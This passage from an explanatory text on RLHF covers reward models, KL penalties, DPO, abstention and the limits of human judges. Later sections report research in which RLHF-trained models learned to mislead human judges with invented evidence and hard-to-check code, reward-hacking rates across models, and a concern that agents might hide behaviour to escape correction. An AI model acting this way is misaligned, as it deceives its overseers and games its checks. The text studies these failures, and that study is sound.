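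$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

If two replies have the same score, people should choose each half the time. A gap of 1 means they prefer the higher-scoring reply about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gives to the person's choice. It is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.31 when the preferred reply is 1 point ahead, and 1.31 when it is 1 point behind.

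The reward model predicts choices from the differences between scores, so adding 5 points to the score of every reply to a given prompt would not change its predictions. A score therefore shows how a reply compares with other replies to the same prompt, not whether any of them is good.

The formula also assumes that all the choices come from one underlying scale, which can fail when people disagree. Suppose one rater ranks three replies A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, and the best fit gives all three replies the same score. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, note that such cycles often arise when developers pool judgements from people with different views.

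### Raising the score without straying too far

In the last phase, the language model learns from the scores of its own new replies. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), limits how far the probabilities can move in one update. The aim is to find the policy π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

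averaged over prompts. The second expectation is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows as the new policy favours replies that the reference model would seldom give. The number β sets the price of moving away.

The penalty is there because the reward model has learned only from replies like those the reference model writes, so its scores may be wrong for other kinds of replies. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring replies that exploit these errors.

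The best policy under this objective has an exact formula:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Here *Z*(*x*) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula holds because the objective can be rewritten as β log *Z*(*x*) minus β times the KL divergence of π from π\*. The first term doesn't depend on π, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens when π equals π\*.

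Suppose the reference model has three possible replies after the customer in the support conversation says that only the laptop loses its connection. The reward model scores these replies 0, 1 and 2.

| Reply | Reference probability | Reward | Probability at β = 1 | Probability at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart the router | 0.70 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Update the laptop's wireless driver | 0.25 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
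| Forget the network and rejoin it | 0.05 | 2 | 0.21 | 0.52 |

At β = 1, the formula multiplies the three reference probabilities by $e^0$, $e^1$ and $e^2$, which gives 0.70, 0.68 and 0.37. Dividing these by their sum, 1.75, gives the probabilities in the table. Halving β squares the multipliers, which makes the rarest reply the most probable. Lowering the temperature of the reference model would instead favour the advice about the router.

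The penalty keeps the policy from moving all the way to the best reply. At β = 1, a model that always gave the third reply would get a reward of 2 and a penalty of log(1/0.05), or about 3, for a total of about −1. The reference model has no penalty and a total of 0.35. The policy in the table does better than both, with a reward of 0.81, a penalty of 0.25 and a total of 0.56.

A reply with a reference probability of 0 stays at 0, whatever its reward. Language models seldom give a reply a probability of exactly zero, but the probability of a very rare reply is also hard to raise. At β = 1, a reply with a reference probability of one in a million would need to score about 13.5 points more than the advice about the router to become equally probable. Training would also have to sample it by chance before the reward model could score it. RLHF therefore mostly shifts probability among replies that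 the reference model can already write, and developers may need demonstrations to make a new kind of reply probable enough for RLHF to reinforce.

The same formula underlies direct preference optimization (DPO). Rafailov and colleagues solved it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every reply to a prompt, so it cancels out when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one score from the other. Developers can then train the language model directly, so that its probabilities, relative to the reference model's, predict which reply people chose.

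### Recognising a better answer and writing one

The proof that an exact imitator can't beat its best source doesn't apply to this policy, because the policy depends on reward as well as on what people wrote. But the policy can outperform those people only if the comparisons contain information that the demonstrations lack.

People may be able to recognise a better answer than they can write. A contractor who would not have thought of making the laptop forget the network may still see, when shown both replies, that this suits a fault on one device better than restarting the router. The comparison records that judgement, whereas a demonstration by the same contractor would have taught the model to suggest restarting the router.

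Comparisons also show which mistakes the model actually makes and which of them matter. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) points out that the imitation loss does not distinguish between making up a fact and choosing a different synonym. In an example from Yang's lecture, the demonstration calls a programme a fantasy show. A model that writes "adventure" is nearly right and one that writes "musical" is badly wrong. The loss treats both words as errors of the same kind, but a person comparing the two sentences would see that "musical" is the worse error.

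The reason to train a reward model and have it score new replies is less clear, because DPO can learn from the same comparisons directly and the new replies contain no new human judgements. Swamy and colleagues proved that the two methods lead to the same policy if optimisation is perfect and the reward model and the policy can represent the same range of preferences. But when they tested both methods on a summarisation task, with the same starting model, comparisons and optimiser, using a reward model produced better results. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the summaries 10 to 12 percentage points more often with that method, and the gap stayed about that size as the researchers varied the number of comparisons.

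The explanation that held up best in tests by Swamy and colleagues is that judging is simpler than writing, so training a good judge takes fewer comparisons than training a good writer would. Reinforcement learning then has to search only among policies that a fairly simple judge rates highly. Swamy and colleagues doubt another common explanation, that the model learns to recover from its own mistakes, because a language model can't take back a token unless developers give it a way to backtrack.

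If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when writing is no harder than judging. With two-word summaries, the advantage shrank to about 1 point at most. It vanished when the researchers scored summaries by how closely their words matched one particular human summary. A judge would need to know that summary, and anyone who knew it could copy it out. In the ordinary task, a reward model much smaller than the writing model picked out good summaries almost as well as one of equal size.

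These experiments show how the gap between models' ability to judge text and their ability to write it helps training get more out of a limited number of comparisons. Whether the same gap in people can let a model write better than its demonstrators is a separate question, and answering it requires a comparison with human writing.

### Summaries that readers preferred to the originals

Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI made that comparison two years before ChatGPT. They used Reddit posts whose writers had added a short summary, known there as a TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"). Filtering left about 123,000 posts, mostly about relationships, with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens.

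The researchers first trained models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters to imitate the authors' summaries. They then hired contractors to compare pairs of summaries, some by models and some by the original authors, and released a dataset of about 65,000 comparisons. They trained the contractors closely, answered their questions in a shared chat room and dismissed those who performed worst. On a subset of the comparisons, contractors agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The rest of the procedure was as described above, with β set to 0.05.

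Contractors preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries to those written by the texts' own authors 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an imitation model ten times as large. Both models wrote at temperature 0, so the imitation model already had whatever benefit comes from giving the most probable answer, but contractors still tended to prefer the human summaries it was trained to imitate.

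The larger RLHF model did better still, but it also wrote longer summaries, which contractors tended to favour. Correcting for length lowered how often they preferred its summaries to the authors' by about 5 points, to about 65%. When contractors marked summaries out of 7, they gave this model's summaries full marks 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the authors' and 20% for those of the imitation model of the same size.

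The result was weaker on news. Without training the models further, the researchers had them summarise articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, and contractors again scored the summaries out of 7.

| Summary of a news article | Average mark | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| First three sentences of the article | 6.23 | 475 |
| Human-written highlights | 5.54 | 314 |
| 6.7-billion-parameter model, imitation of news highlights | 5.40 | 300 |
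| 6.7-billion-parameter model, RLHF on Reddit posts | 5.25 | 175 |
| 6.7-billion-parameter model, imitation of Reddit summaries | 4.41 | 127 |

Training on comparisons carried over to news much better than training on imitation did. However, the comparison-trained model's summaries didn't beat the human-written highlights, and copying the start of the article beat both. The highlights were a poor standard. The researchers examined 20 cases in which contractors had rated the highlights far below the article's first three sentences. In 13, the highlights left out a key point, often because their writers assumed readers had seen the headline. In 10, they contained information that was not in the article.

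The Reddit result has a similar weakness, because the Reddit users were not trying to write exemplary summaries. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) hired experienced annotators to summarise posts from the same dataset. Evaluators preferred the annotators' summaries to the Reddit users' 72% of the time. The team's best system learned from written criticism and then used a reward model to choose the best of 64 attempts. Evaluators preferred its summaries to the annotators' about 51% of the time, roughly a draw. The system was trained differently from the 2020 models, so this doesn't repeat the earlier test, but it suggests that a model's win over human writers depends a good deal on who those writers are.

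The 2020 result could also have a second explanation. The demonstrations came from Reddit users and the comparisons from trained contractors, so the model may have improved because it learned from more careful people, whether or not those people could recognise better summaries than they could write. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed the contractors to spend as much time writing summaries as they had spent comparing them. Stiennon and colleagues say the cost kept them from collecting these demonstrations. Their experiment shows that preference judgements can help a model outperform the people it first imitated, but not that the model wrote better summaries than its judges could have written.

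### Copying answers to questions the model can't answer

A model can summarise a post using only the prompt, but answering a question such as "What are common causes of flu?" depends on knowledge the model has stored. The language researcher Yoav Goldberg (2023) argued that demonstrations do harm for questions like this. He credited the argument to a talk by John Schulman of OpenAI.

If a model already has a fact, training it to imitate a correct answer teaches it to use that fact. If it lacks the fact, imitation still raises the probability of the answer. At best, the model then memorises one more fact, but it may instead generalise and learn to give confident answers without any basis for them. The people who write the demonstrations can't avoid this, because they don't know which facts the model has.

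Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers. Invented answers are usually wrong and score badly, so in the long run the model does better by relying on what it knows or declining to answer. Goldberg counts any method that scores a model's own answers as reinforcement learning, so the argument depends on where the answers come from rather than on a particular algorithm.

The argument also applies when developers train a small model to copy a stronger model's answers. The two models have different knowledge, so the small one may learn to invent answers to questions that only the stronger one could answer, and to reply "I don't know" to questions it could have answered itself.

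Goldberg concluded that truthful answers require reinforcement learning. Later work supports the diagnosis better than the conclusion, because trainers can find out, at least roughly, what a model knows. *KARL* (2026) describes R-Tuning, which samples several answers to each question from the model and changes the training target to "I don't know" where the model is uncertain. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) treats a question as known if the model answered it correctly before the extra training. Demonstrations that use these checks no longer push the model to answer every question.

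*KARL* objects that supervised versions of this approach teach a model to memorise particular patterns of refusal, when it needs to learn to judge where its knowledge ends. It also objects that trainers have to repeat the probing for each model because every model knows different things, which is the difficulty Goldberg started from.

Reinforcement learning doesn't solve the problem automatically either. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected reward than "I don't know". *TIAR* (2026) makes this criticism of training that rewards only verified correct answers, which it compares to producing a good test taker. Now suppose that an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *c* points. A model that is right with probability *p* gains from answering only if

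$$p - c(1 - p) > 0, \quad \text{that is, if } p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With a 3-point penalty for a wrong answer, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. Goldberg suggested rewards of this kind in 2023 but warned that they are hard to get right. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also builds abstention into training, on the grounds that ordinary imitation and RLHF have reduced invented answers but not eliminated them.

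The formula for the best policy also implies that training cannot reward the reply "I don't know" if the model never gives it. Goldberg proposed first teaching the phrase by demonstration, then using reinforcement learning to teach the model when to use it.

In RLHF, the score comes from people's preferences, not from an answer key. A rater will prefer "I don't know" to a confident, made-up answer only if they notice that the answer is false.

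### Why raters undervalue a question

RLHF on single replies does little to teach a model to ask for information that it needs and only the user has. A rater who sees a full answer next to a clarifying question has to guess how the user would respond to the question and what the model would do with the response. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, argue that raters can hardly tell which reply is better without seeing how the conversation continues.

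Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspected that models rarely asked clarifying questions because preferences were collected this way. They gave GPT-4 and Gemini a question about football, and each model's answer used only one meaning of the word.

To fix this, they let the conversation run for one more exchange before judging it. They used search questions for which several annotators had identified different correct answers, and simulated one user for each answer. When the model asked a clarifying question, each simulated user replied based on the answer they were looking for, and a model then gave each user a final answer. The score was the share of users who got the answer they wanted.

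Suppose two of four users mean American football and two mean soccer. A direct answer about soccer scores at most 0.5, while a clarifying question that leads to the right answer for everyone scores 1. If the question leads to the right answer for only two users, the scores tie and the direct answer is preferred, which discourages needless questions.

The researchers trained three models in this way and compared them with models trained on ordinary single-reply preferences. The new training raised F1 by 4–5%. F1 combines the share of the model's answers that were right with the share of the right answers it found. The models also became 3% more accurate in deciding whether to ask at all. The gains are modest, and the users were simulated in both training and testing.

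### Judging whole conversations

Lang and colleagues went further and collected preferences between entire conversations. In their main test, one language model played a teacher and another a student, and the teacher did not know at the start how the student liked to learn. Gemini Ultra, a larger language model, read pairs of finished lessons and chose the better one. The researchers trained some teachers on these choices and others on judgements of single replies. They also developed a method called MTPO, which looks for a policy whose conversations the judge would prefer to those of any other policy. MTPO uses no scores, so it does not assume that preferences fit on one scale.

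The table shows how often Gemini Ultra preferred lessons by teachers trained on whole conversations to lessons by a teacher trained with single-reply RLHF.

| Training on whole conversations | Teacher with 770 million parameters | Teacher with 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 55% | 82% |
| MTPO (best version) | 72% | 95% |

Another comparison tested whether showing the judge what each reply leads to is enough. The researchers took two replies at the same point in a lesson, continued both lessons to the end and then asked for a judgement. RLHF on these judgements worked no better than RLHF on judgements of the replies alone, according to a smaller model that served as judge. Whole-conversation RLHF beat RLHF on the judgements with continuations 59% of the time. Lang and colleagues suggest that the continuations showed what the old policy would do next, and became misleading as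 training changed the policy. The judgements used by Zhang, Knox and Choi could not go out of date in this way, because the model that answered after the clarifying question was kept fixed.

In a second test, a model played a car dealer trying to get the highest price. The researchers trained one dealer with ordinary reinforcement learning on the sale price and another with MTPO on comparisons of whole conversations, which they derived from the prices. The dealers earned average rewards of 58.4 and 58.6. So comparisons were enough to teach the same long-term goal, even though each one records only which of two sales was better, not by how much.

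*CollabLLM* describes a way to score single replies by their later effects without waiting for whole conversations. For each reply the model considers, GPT-4o-mini plays a user with a particular goal and continues the conversation for a few turns. The reply's score is the average score of the whole conversation across these simulated continuations. Each conversation is scored on task success and how engaging it was, minus a penalty for length. Because the simulation runs again as the model changes, the scores can reflect the model's current behaviour.

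The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters this way and compared it with the same model given only an instruction to ask questions. The best variant on each task raised accuracy on mathematics problems from 12.5% to 16.5% and the share of programs that passed their tests from 11% to 14%. The instruction alone helped a little, but it also led the model to ask unnecessary questions.

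The researchers also trained a version on the same mixture of rewards without looking ahead. On a document-writing task, the versions that looked ahead produced better documents with less text for the user to read. Since the versions differed only in how far they looked ahead, this is good evidence that looking ahead matters. In a separate study, 201 people wrote documents with an AI assistant, and those who used the new model were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time. But the training used reference solutions and a language model's ratings, not people's preferences.

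The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) reports that other researchers have adapted DPO to multi-turn agent tasks. *When and What to Ask* (2026) gives the model deliberately degraded questions, lets it converse, and scores both its final answer and how many of the missing points it asked about.

But a model can correctly decide when to ask a question and still get the final answer wrong. In *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026), a version of the Qwen model chose correctly between asking and answering about 94% of the time, but its final answer was right only about 35% of the time, and at most about 20% of the time on ambiguous questions. A reward based on the end of the conversation would account for these wrong answers, unlike a reward for asking good questions.

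The short horizon therefore comes from how developers usually collect preferences, not from preferences themselves. The Bradley–Terry formula works just as well when $y_1$ and $y_2$ are whole conversations. In practice, though, a rater who compares two conversations of ten replies each has far more to read and still makes only one choice, which training must then spread over twenty replies. Someone also has to hold those conversations, so most of these experiments used language models in place of users and judges, which makes their results less certain for real people.

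## How the judge's ability limits the model

Preference training can teach a model only the differences between replies that a judge can recognise. This limit is usually higher than the limit on imitation, because people can often recognise a better answer than they could write.

The Bradley–Terry formula shows what happens near this limit. Suppose one of two replies really is better, and let *p* be the probability that a judge chooses it. With enough judgements, the reward model scores the better reply higher by

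$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Judges can be quite unreliable and still teach a model to prefer the better reply. If *p*, the chance that a judge picks the better reply, is 0.6, that reply's reward is 0.41 points higher. With β at 0.05, as Stiennon and colleagues set it for summaries, the best policy multiplies the odds of the better reply over the other by about 3,300. Random mistakes by judges therefore cancel out, much as random mistakes by writers do when a model samples at a low temperature.

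If judges can't tell the replies apart, *p* is 0.5 and the lead is zero. Training then leaves the odds between the replies the same as in the reference model, however many judgements the developer buys. This could happen if a contractor who knows little about wireless networks had to choose between a reply that suggests updating the laptop's driver and one that suggests making the laptop rejoin the network.

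If *p* is below 0.5, the reward model learns the wrong ranking. A contractor might choose a reply that confidently blames a supposedly known defect in that brand of laptop, even though the language model made the defect up. More judgements of this kind would only strengthen the wrong ranking, and training would make the language model invent defects more often.

### Judging before the results are in

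In 2022, Levine argued for learning from outcomes partly because people can't reward a move whose merit they don't notice, which is the first of these failures. David Silver and Richard Sutton, both pioneers of reinforcement learning, extended this point into a general argument against relying on human judgement in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025).

Silver and Sutton object to what they call human prejudgement. For example, an expert reads a health assistant's advice, or a scientific agent's plan for an experiment, and decides whether it is good before anyone has acted on it. The reward then measures the expert's expectations rather than the results. Silver and Sutton argue that this usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because the agent can't discover strategies that the rater undervalues.

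They extend the argument to reasoning. An agent trained on human thoughts and expert answers from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on material from 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by making predictions and running experiments, but an agent that learns only from approved answers can't correct its thinking this way.

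Silver and Sutton propose *grounded rewards*, which come from the environment after the agent has acted. A health assistant could learn from a user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor could learn from exam results. Their main example of a system that already learns from experience is AlphaProof, which won a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more by trial and error, using a program that checks proofs.

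People can supply grounded rewards too, if they judge a result after it happens. Someone who eats a cake and says it was tasty is reporting a result, while an expert who approves the recipe is guessing how the cake will taste. In the support case, the customer who says that the laptop now works gives a grounded reward, but the contractor who compares two possible replies does not.

The argument holds where judges can't see the improvement, but Silver and Sutton don't measure how often that happens. AlphaProof is also a favourable case, because its checker determines whether each proof is correct. Few conversations end with such a clear result. A judge's blind spots can also make a model worse, not just limit its progress, because training can teach the model to make errors the judge misses.

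### Pushing a reward model too far

The reward model adds its own mistakes to the judges', and reinforcement learning trains the language model to give more of the replies that the reward model overrates. At first this does little harm, because most high-scoring replies are good. As training continues, the score keeps rising while the real quality of the replies levels off and then falls. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*.

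A small example produces the whole curve. Suppose the reference model tells the customer to restart the router 70% of the time and to rejoin the network 29% of the time, and blames an invented defect the remaining 1%. The reward model scores these replies 0, 2 and 4. Their real values are 0, 2 and 0, so its only mistake concerns the rarest reply. The formula for the best policy then gives these results as the penalty β falls:

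| β | Probability of "rejoin the network" | Probability of the invented defect | Average score | Average real value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 1.20 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 1.91 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 3.26 | 0.68 |
| 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 3.98 | 0.02 |

The useful reply gains first because it starts out 29 times as common as the invented defect. With a weaker penalty, the difference in scores outweighs that initial advantage. A developer who watched only the average score would see steady improvement down the table, even though the real value peaked and then fell almost to nothing.

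Stiennon and colleagues found the same pattern with human readers. Light optimisation against their reward model improved the summaries, but readers liked them less as optimisation became heavier, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with the readers' preferences.

Developers can limit the damage by keeping β high or stopping early. They can also collect new comparisons of the replies the model has come to favour. A contractor who looks up the laptop and finds no such defect will mark that reply down, and the next reward model will score it lower. Collecting new comparisons works only if the judge notices what is wrong.

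### When training fools the judge

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF could produce errors that judges miss. They measured three things separately: whether an answer was correct, whether a person thought it was correct, and what score it received in training. Earlier research had mostly studied models that exploit the training score in ways a person would spot at once, or models that researchers had set up to deceive.

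In the first task, question answering, the model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens, a question and two possible answers, and had to choose one answer and argue for it. Groups of three to five people with no time limit had established the right answers. In the second task, programming, the model wrote a Python program to solve a problem. The program counted as correct if it passed all the tests supplied with the problem, about 34 on average.

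The researchers trained two models with 7 billion parameters, one for each task, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. For question answering, they tried two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from the general preferences of users on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two models.

The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they used a crude rule instead. In a pilot study, people had judged programs largely by writing a few simple tests, 2.4 on average, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This rule predicted people's verdicts better than the full set of tests did, with a correlation of 0.59 against 0.49. For comparison, the correlation between two people's verdicts was 0.63.

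Human judges then assessed answers from before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which were which. For question answering, 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes for each answer. For programming, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

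Correctness barely changed in any of the three set-ups, but the judges' verdicts did.

| | Questions, reward from judgements of similar arguments | Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in share of answers judges approved | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Share of verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong answers judged correct | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

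The last row covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't be due to harder problems. In the first column, judges ended up wrong more often than if they had guessed at random.

The judges had not become careless either. Those who assessed programs spent slightly longer on the later ones, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of judges, depending on the set-up, made more mistakes after the training, so the result did not come from a few gullible people.

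Wen and colleagues read the answers to find out how this happened. Before reinforcement learning, the question-answering model often undermined its own arguments, for instance by defending one answer at first and the other by the end. Afterwards, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and the evidence it invented was more persuasive. In one case it supported a wrong answer with made-up statistics, and the judge cited them as a reason to agree.

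The programs became harder to read, with fewer functions and more tangled logic. Judges who couldn't follow the code relied on tests, and wrong programs now often passed every test a judge wrote, even though the model had never seen those tests. One such program passed only 26.8% of the official tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but had a mistake that was easy to find.

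When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled judges far less often. Reinforcement learning could therefore improve these models, but the flawed reward had trained them for something other than correctness.

Most people need around a quarter of an hour to read a 5,000-token passage, so the time limits forced the judges to rely heavily on the model's argument. Wen and colleagues did not test how much longer sessions or more expert judges would have helped. They defend their setup by arguing that much of the feedback developers use comes from untrained, anonymous users who may spend only a minute on it. Their models were also small by present standards. A stronger model would be able to give more correct answers, but it could also argue better for wrong ones.

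Developers may not notice the problem by inspecting a few examples, because they are human judges too. Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs from their model's internal activity. The method they used did little better than chance, although it had been nearly perfect at catching a model deliberately trained to write flawed code.

### Giving the judge help

Developers can try to raise this limit by helping the judge. One way is to have a second model criticise the answer, so that the person only has to check the flaws it points out. Another is debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and the person decides between them. Both methods depend on the fact that confirming a mistake is often easier than finding it, an asymmetry like the one behind preference training itself.

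A developer can also break the task into parts that a judge can check. In the question-answering task, a judge could search the passage for each quotation the model used, which would expose invented evidence in seconds. If a program is made of short functions, a judge can test them one at a time. The less modular programs in the experiment by Wen and colleagues didn't allow this, so a developer who wants checkable parts may have to reward the model explicitly for producing them.

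However, small errors add up. If an answer has ten parts and a judge assesses each one correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of getting all ten right is only about 60%. For some answers, judging the parts also isn't enough to judge the whole. For example, every step of a research plan can be feasible even though the plan isn't worth pursuing.

Wen and colleagues note that most studies of assisted judging had not tested these methods on subtle, misleading errors, which matter most here. An assistant is also useful only if its own judgement is good, which is especially uncertain on questions without a checkable answer.

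*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models judge one such question, which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The test contains 92 pairs of proposals, each chosen because a researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other.

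The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choice 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimated that human researchers would agree 77% of the time. To get this estimate, they took each proposal's score from a randomly chosen researcher in the other discussion pair, so the two scores being compared could come from different people. When they used only pairs of proposals that another researcher had scored both halves of, agreement was 83%, but only 50 of the 92 pairs met this condition.

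Almost all the other models scored within two standard deviations of chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, which is too much to rank the models. Still, the results give little reason to think a model could replace expert judges of research proposals.

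People found the task hard too. Before the discussions, Baig and colleagues estimated agreement between researchers at only 53%. Discussion and a filter for strong confidence raised it to 68%, and requiring a two-point gap brought it to 77%. Some researchers disagreed about whether a technique would work, but others disagreed because someone had misread the proposal. A model might well help a judge with misreadings even if it chose poorly between proposals itself, but the test only measures models as replacements for a judge.

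One commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* suspected the test underrated everyone. By the commenter's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while the model wrote very little before answering and couldn't search the web. Another asked about giving models a discussion stage like the one the researchers had.

The test also treats the researchers' preferences as the right answers, so a model with better judgement than theirs would lose a point each time it was right and they were wrong. Baig and colleagues chose this measure because nobody can yet say which proposals would have turned out best.

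*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) avoided that difficulty by scoring results. Each model received a fixed research problem and designed a series of experiments, which a separate coding agent carried out. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempts with 2.3 times less computing (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.37). The two tests don't contradict each other, because designing experiments for a given problem is a different skill from deciding which problem deserves attention. But only *TasteVal* could have shown a model outperforming its judges.

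### Checks that a program can run

Developers don't need the judge during training when a program can verify the answer. This is why they moved in 2025 to rewarding models for correct mathematics and working code. Models have since surpassed people by the widest margin in mathematics. Fatigue and a confident tone, which can affect a human judge, don't change a proof checker's result.

But an automatic check can also have blind spots. The model that learned to write misleading programs was trained with one, which consisted of two easy tests. Those tests covered less than the full set, but a model trained on either set would learn to pass whatever that set covered.

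*Reward hacking* is learning to satisfy a check without doing the task. In December 2026, TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reported on a new test of it by the security company Gray Swan. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8% across 25 scenarios, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%. Grok 4.7 scored 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. The range suggests that developers can greatly reduce the problem but that many haven't. Gray Swan wants a rate very close to zero, because agents have many chances to cheat each day.

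A low rate on this test doesn't guarantee that a model does what people want. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a review from a few days earlier, Mowshowitz (2026) called GPT-6.2 Astra highly intelligent but poor at working out what the user had asked for. It seemed to him very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader would rate highly. This is one commentator's impression of a problem that a count of cheating in set scenarios could easily miss.

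For most conversations, no program can check what matters. A program can confirm that the customer's laptop is online, but not that an explanation was clear or that career advice was wise. Silver and Sutton would look for other measurable consequences in such cases, and the difficulty is then choosing what to measure.

### The trouble with rewarding consequences

Steven Byrnes replied to Silver and Sutton in *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). Byrnes agrees that agents could become superhuman by learning from experience, but objects that nobody knows how to write a reward that would give such an agent the goals its designers intend.

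A reward can reinforce the wrong behaviour. In a well-known case, an agent playing a boat-racing game scored points by going in circles instead of finishing the course. A health assistant rewarded for its user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps could in principle score highest by forcing the user to exercise. A support agent whose company counts a customer's silence as success has a similar but much milder incentive to make customers stop replying, even if their problems aren't solved.

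Even a good reward might not produce the intended goal. The agent chooses between plans using a learned estimate of future reward, called a *value function*, which can be wrong in situations unlike those the agent has met. Byrnes compares this to people who refuse an addictive drug because they judge the plan by what they value now, even though the drug would feel rewarding. A designer would find it hard to predict an agent that avoids or edits its own reward in this way.

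Silver and Sutton anticipated part of this. They suggested a reward that adapts to the user. For the goal "improve my fitness", the reward would be based on some combination of heart rate, sleep and steps, and the combination would be corrected if the user was later dissatisfied. They hoped a small amount of human feedback could guide a great deal of independent learning this way.

Byrnes replies that adjusting the mixture doesn't help if maximising any of the available mixtures would make a powerful agent dangerous. The proposal also brings back a human judge, the user, who now judges results instead of plans. This is an improvement, but the user can still approve of a result for the wrong reasons. For example, someone may be satisfied with medical advice whose harm won't show for years.

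Today developers deal with misbehaviour by noticing it, changing the reward or the training environment, and trying again. Byrnes expected this to keep working for some time and predicted that companies would soon correct the dishonesty of early 2025 models. Some of the newest models have low rates of cheating, which fits that prediction, but others have high rates, so the correction isn't automatic. Byrnes worries about a later stage, when an agent plans well enough to foresee the correction and hides what it is doing. Tests on current models can't show whether that will happen.

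In the comments on Byrnes's post, one reader leaned towards thinking that developers would have to solve reward hacking anyway to reach extreme capabilities, and that the same tools would help with alignment. Another expected that developers would patch the failures they could find, and that the patches would work until the agent reached a situation nobody had tested.

Byrnes did not fully extend the warning to the language models of 2025. Most of their behaviour came from predicting human text, so a model that seemed kind had probably picked up the habits of kind people. On this view, imitation limits both how good a model's replies can be and how strange its motives can become. An agent that learned almost entirely from the consequences of its actions would lack that protection against strange motives.

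The disagreement is about strategies that people don't understand. Silver and Sutton want to stop relying on human judges mainly so that agents can find such strategies. Byrnes points out that some of Silver's colleagues at DeepMind treat them as a danger to be trained away, because people can't tell whether a plan they don't understand is brilliant or harmful. A reward that covered only the next hour would give an agent less reason to make drastic plans, but would also remove much of the long-term planning that made consequences attractive as a reward.

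## How offline reinforcement learning improves on the conversations in a log

A company that wants to reward an agent for the consequences of its replies can use its old conversations, which show what many different replies led to, instead of letting the agent experiment on customers. Offline reinforcement learning tries nothing new during training, yet Levine wrote that it often improves significantly on the best behaviour in such a record.

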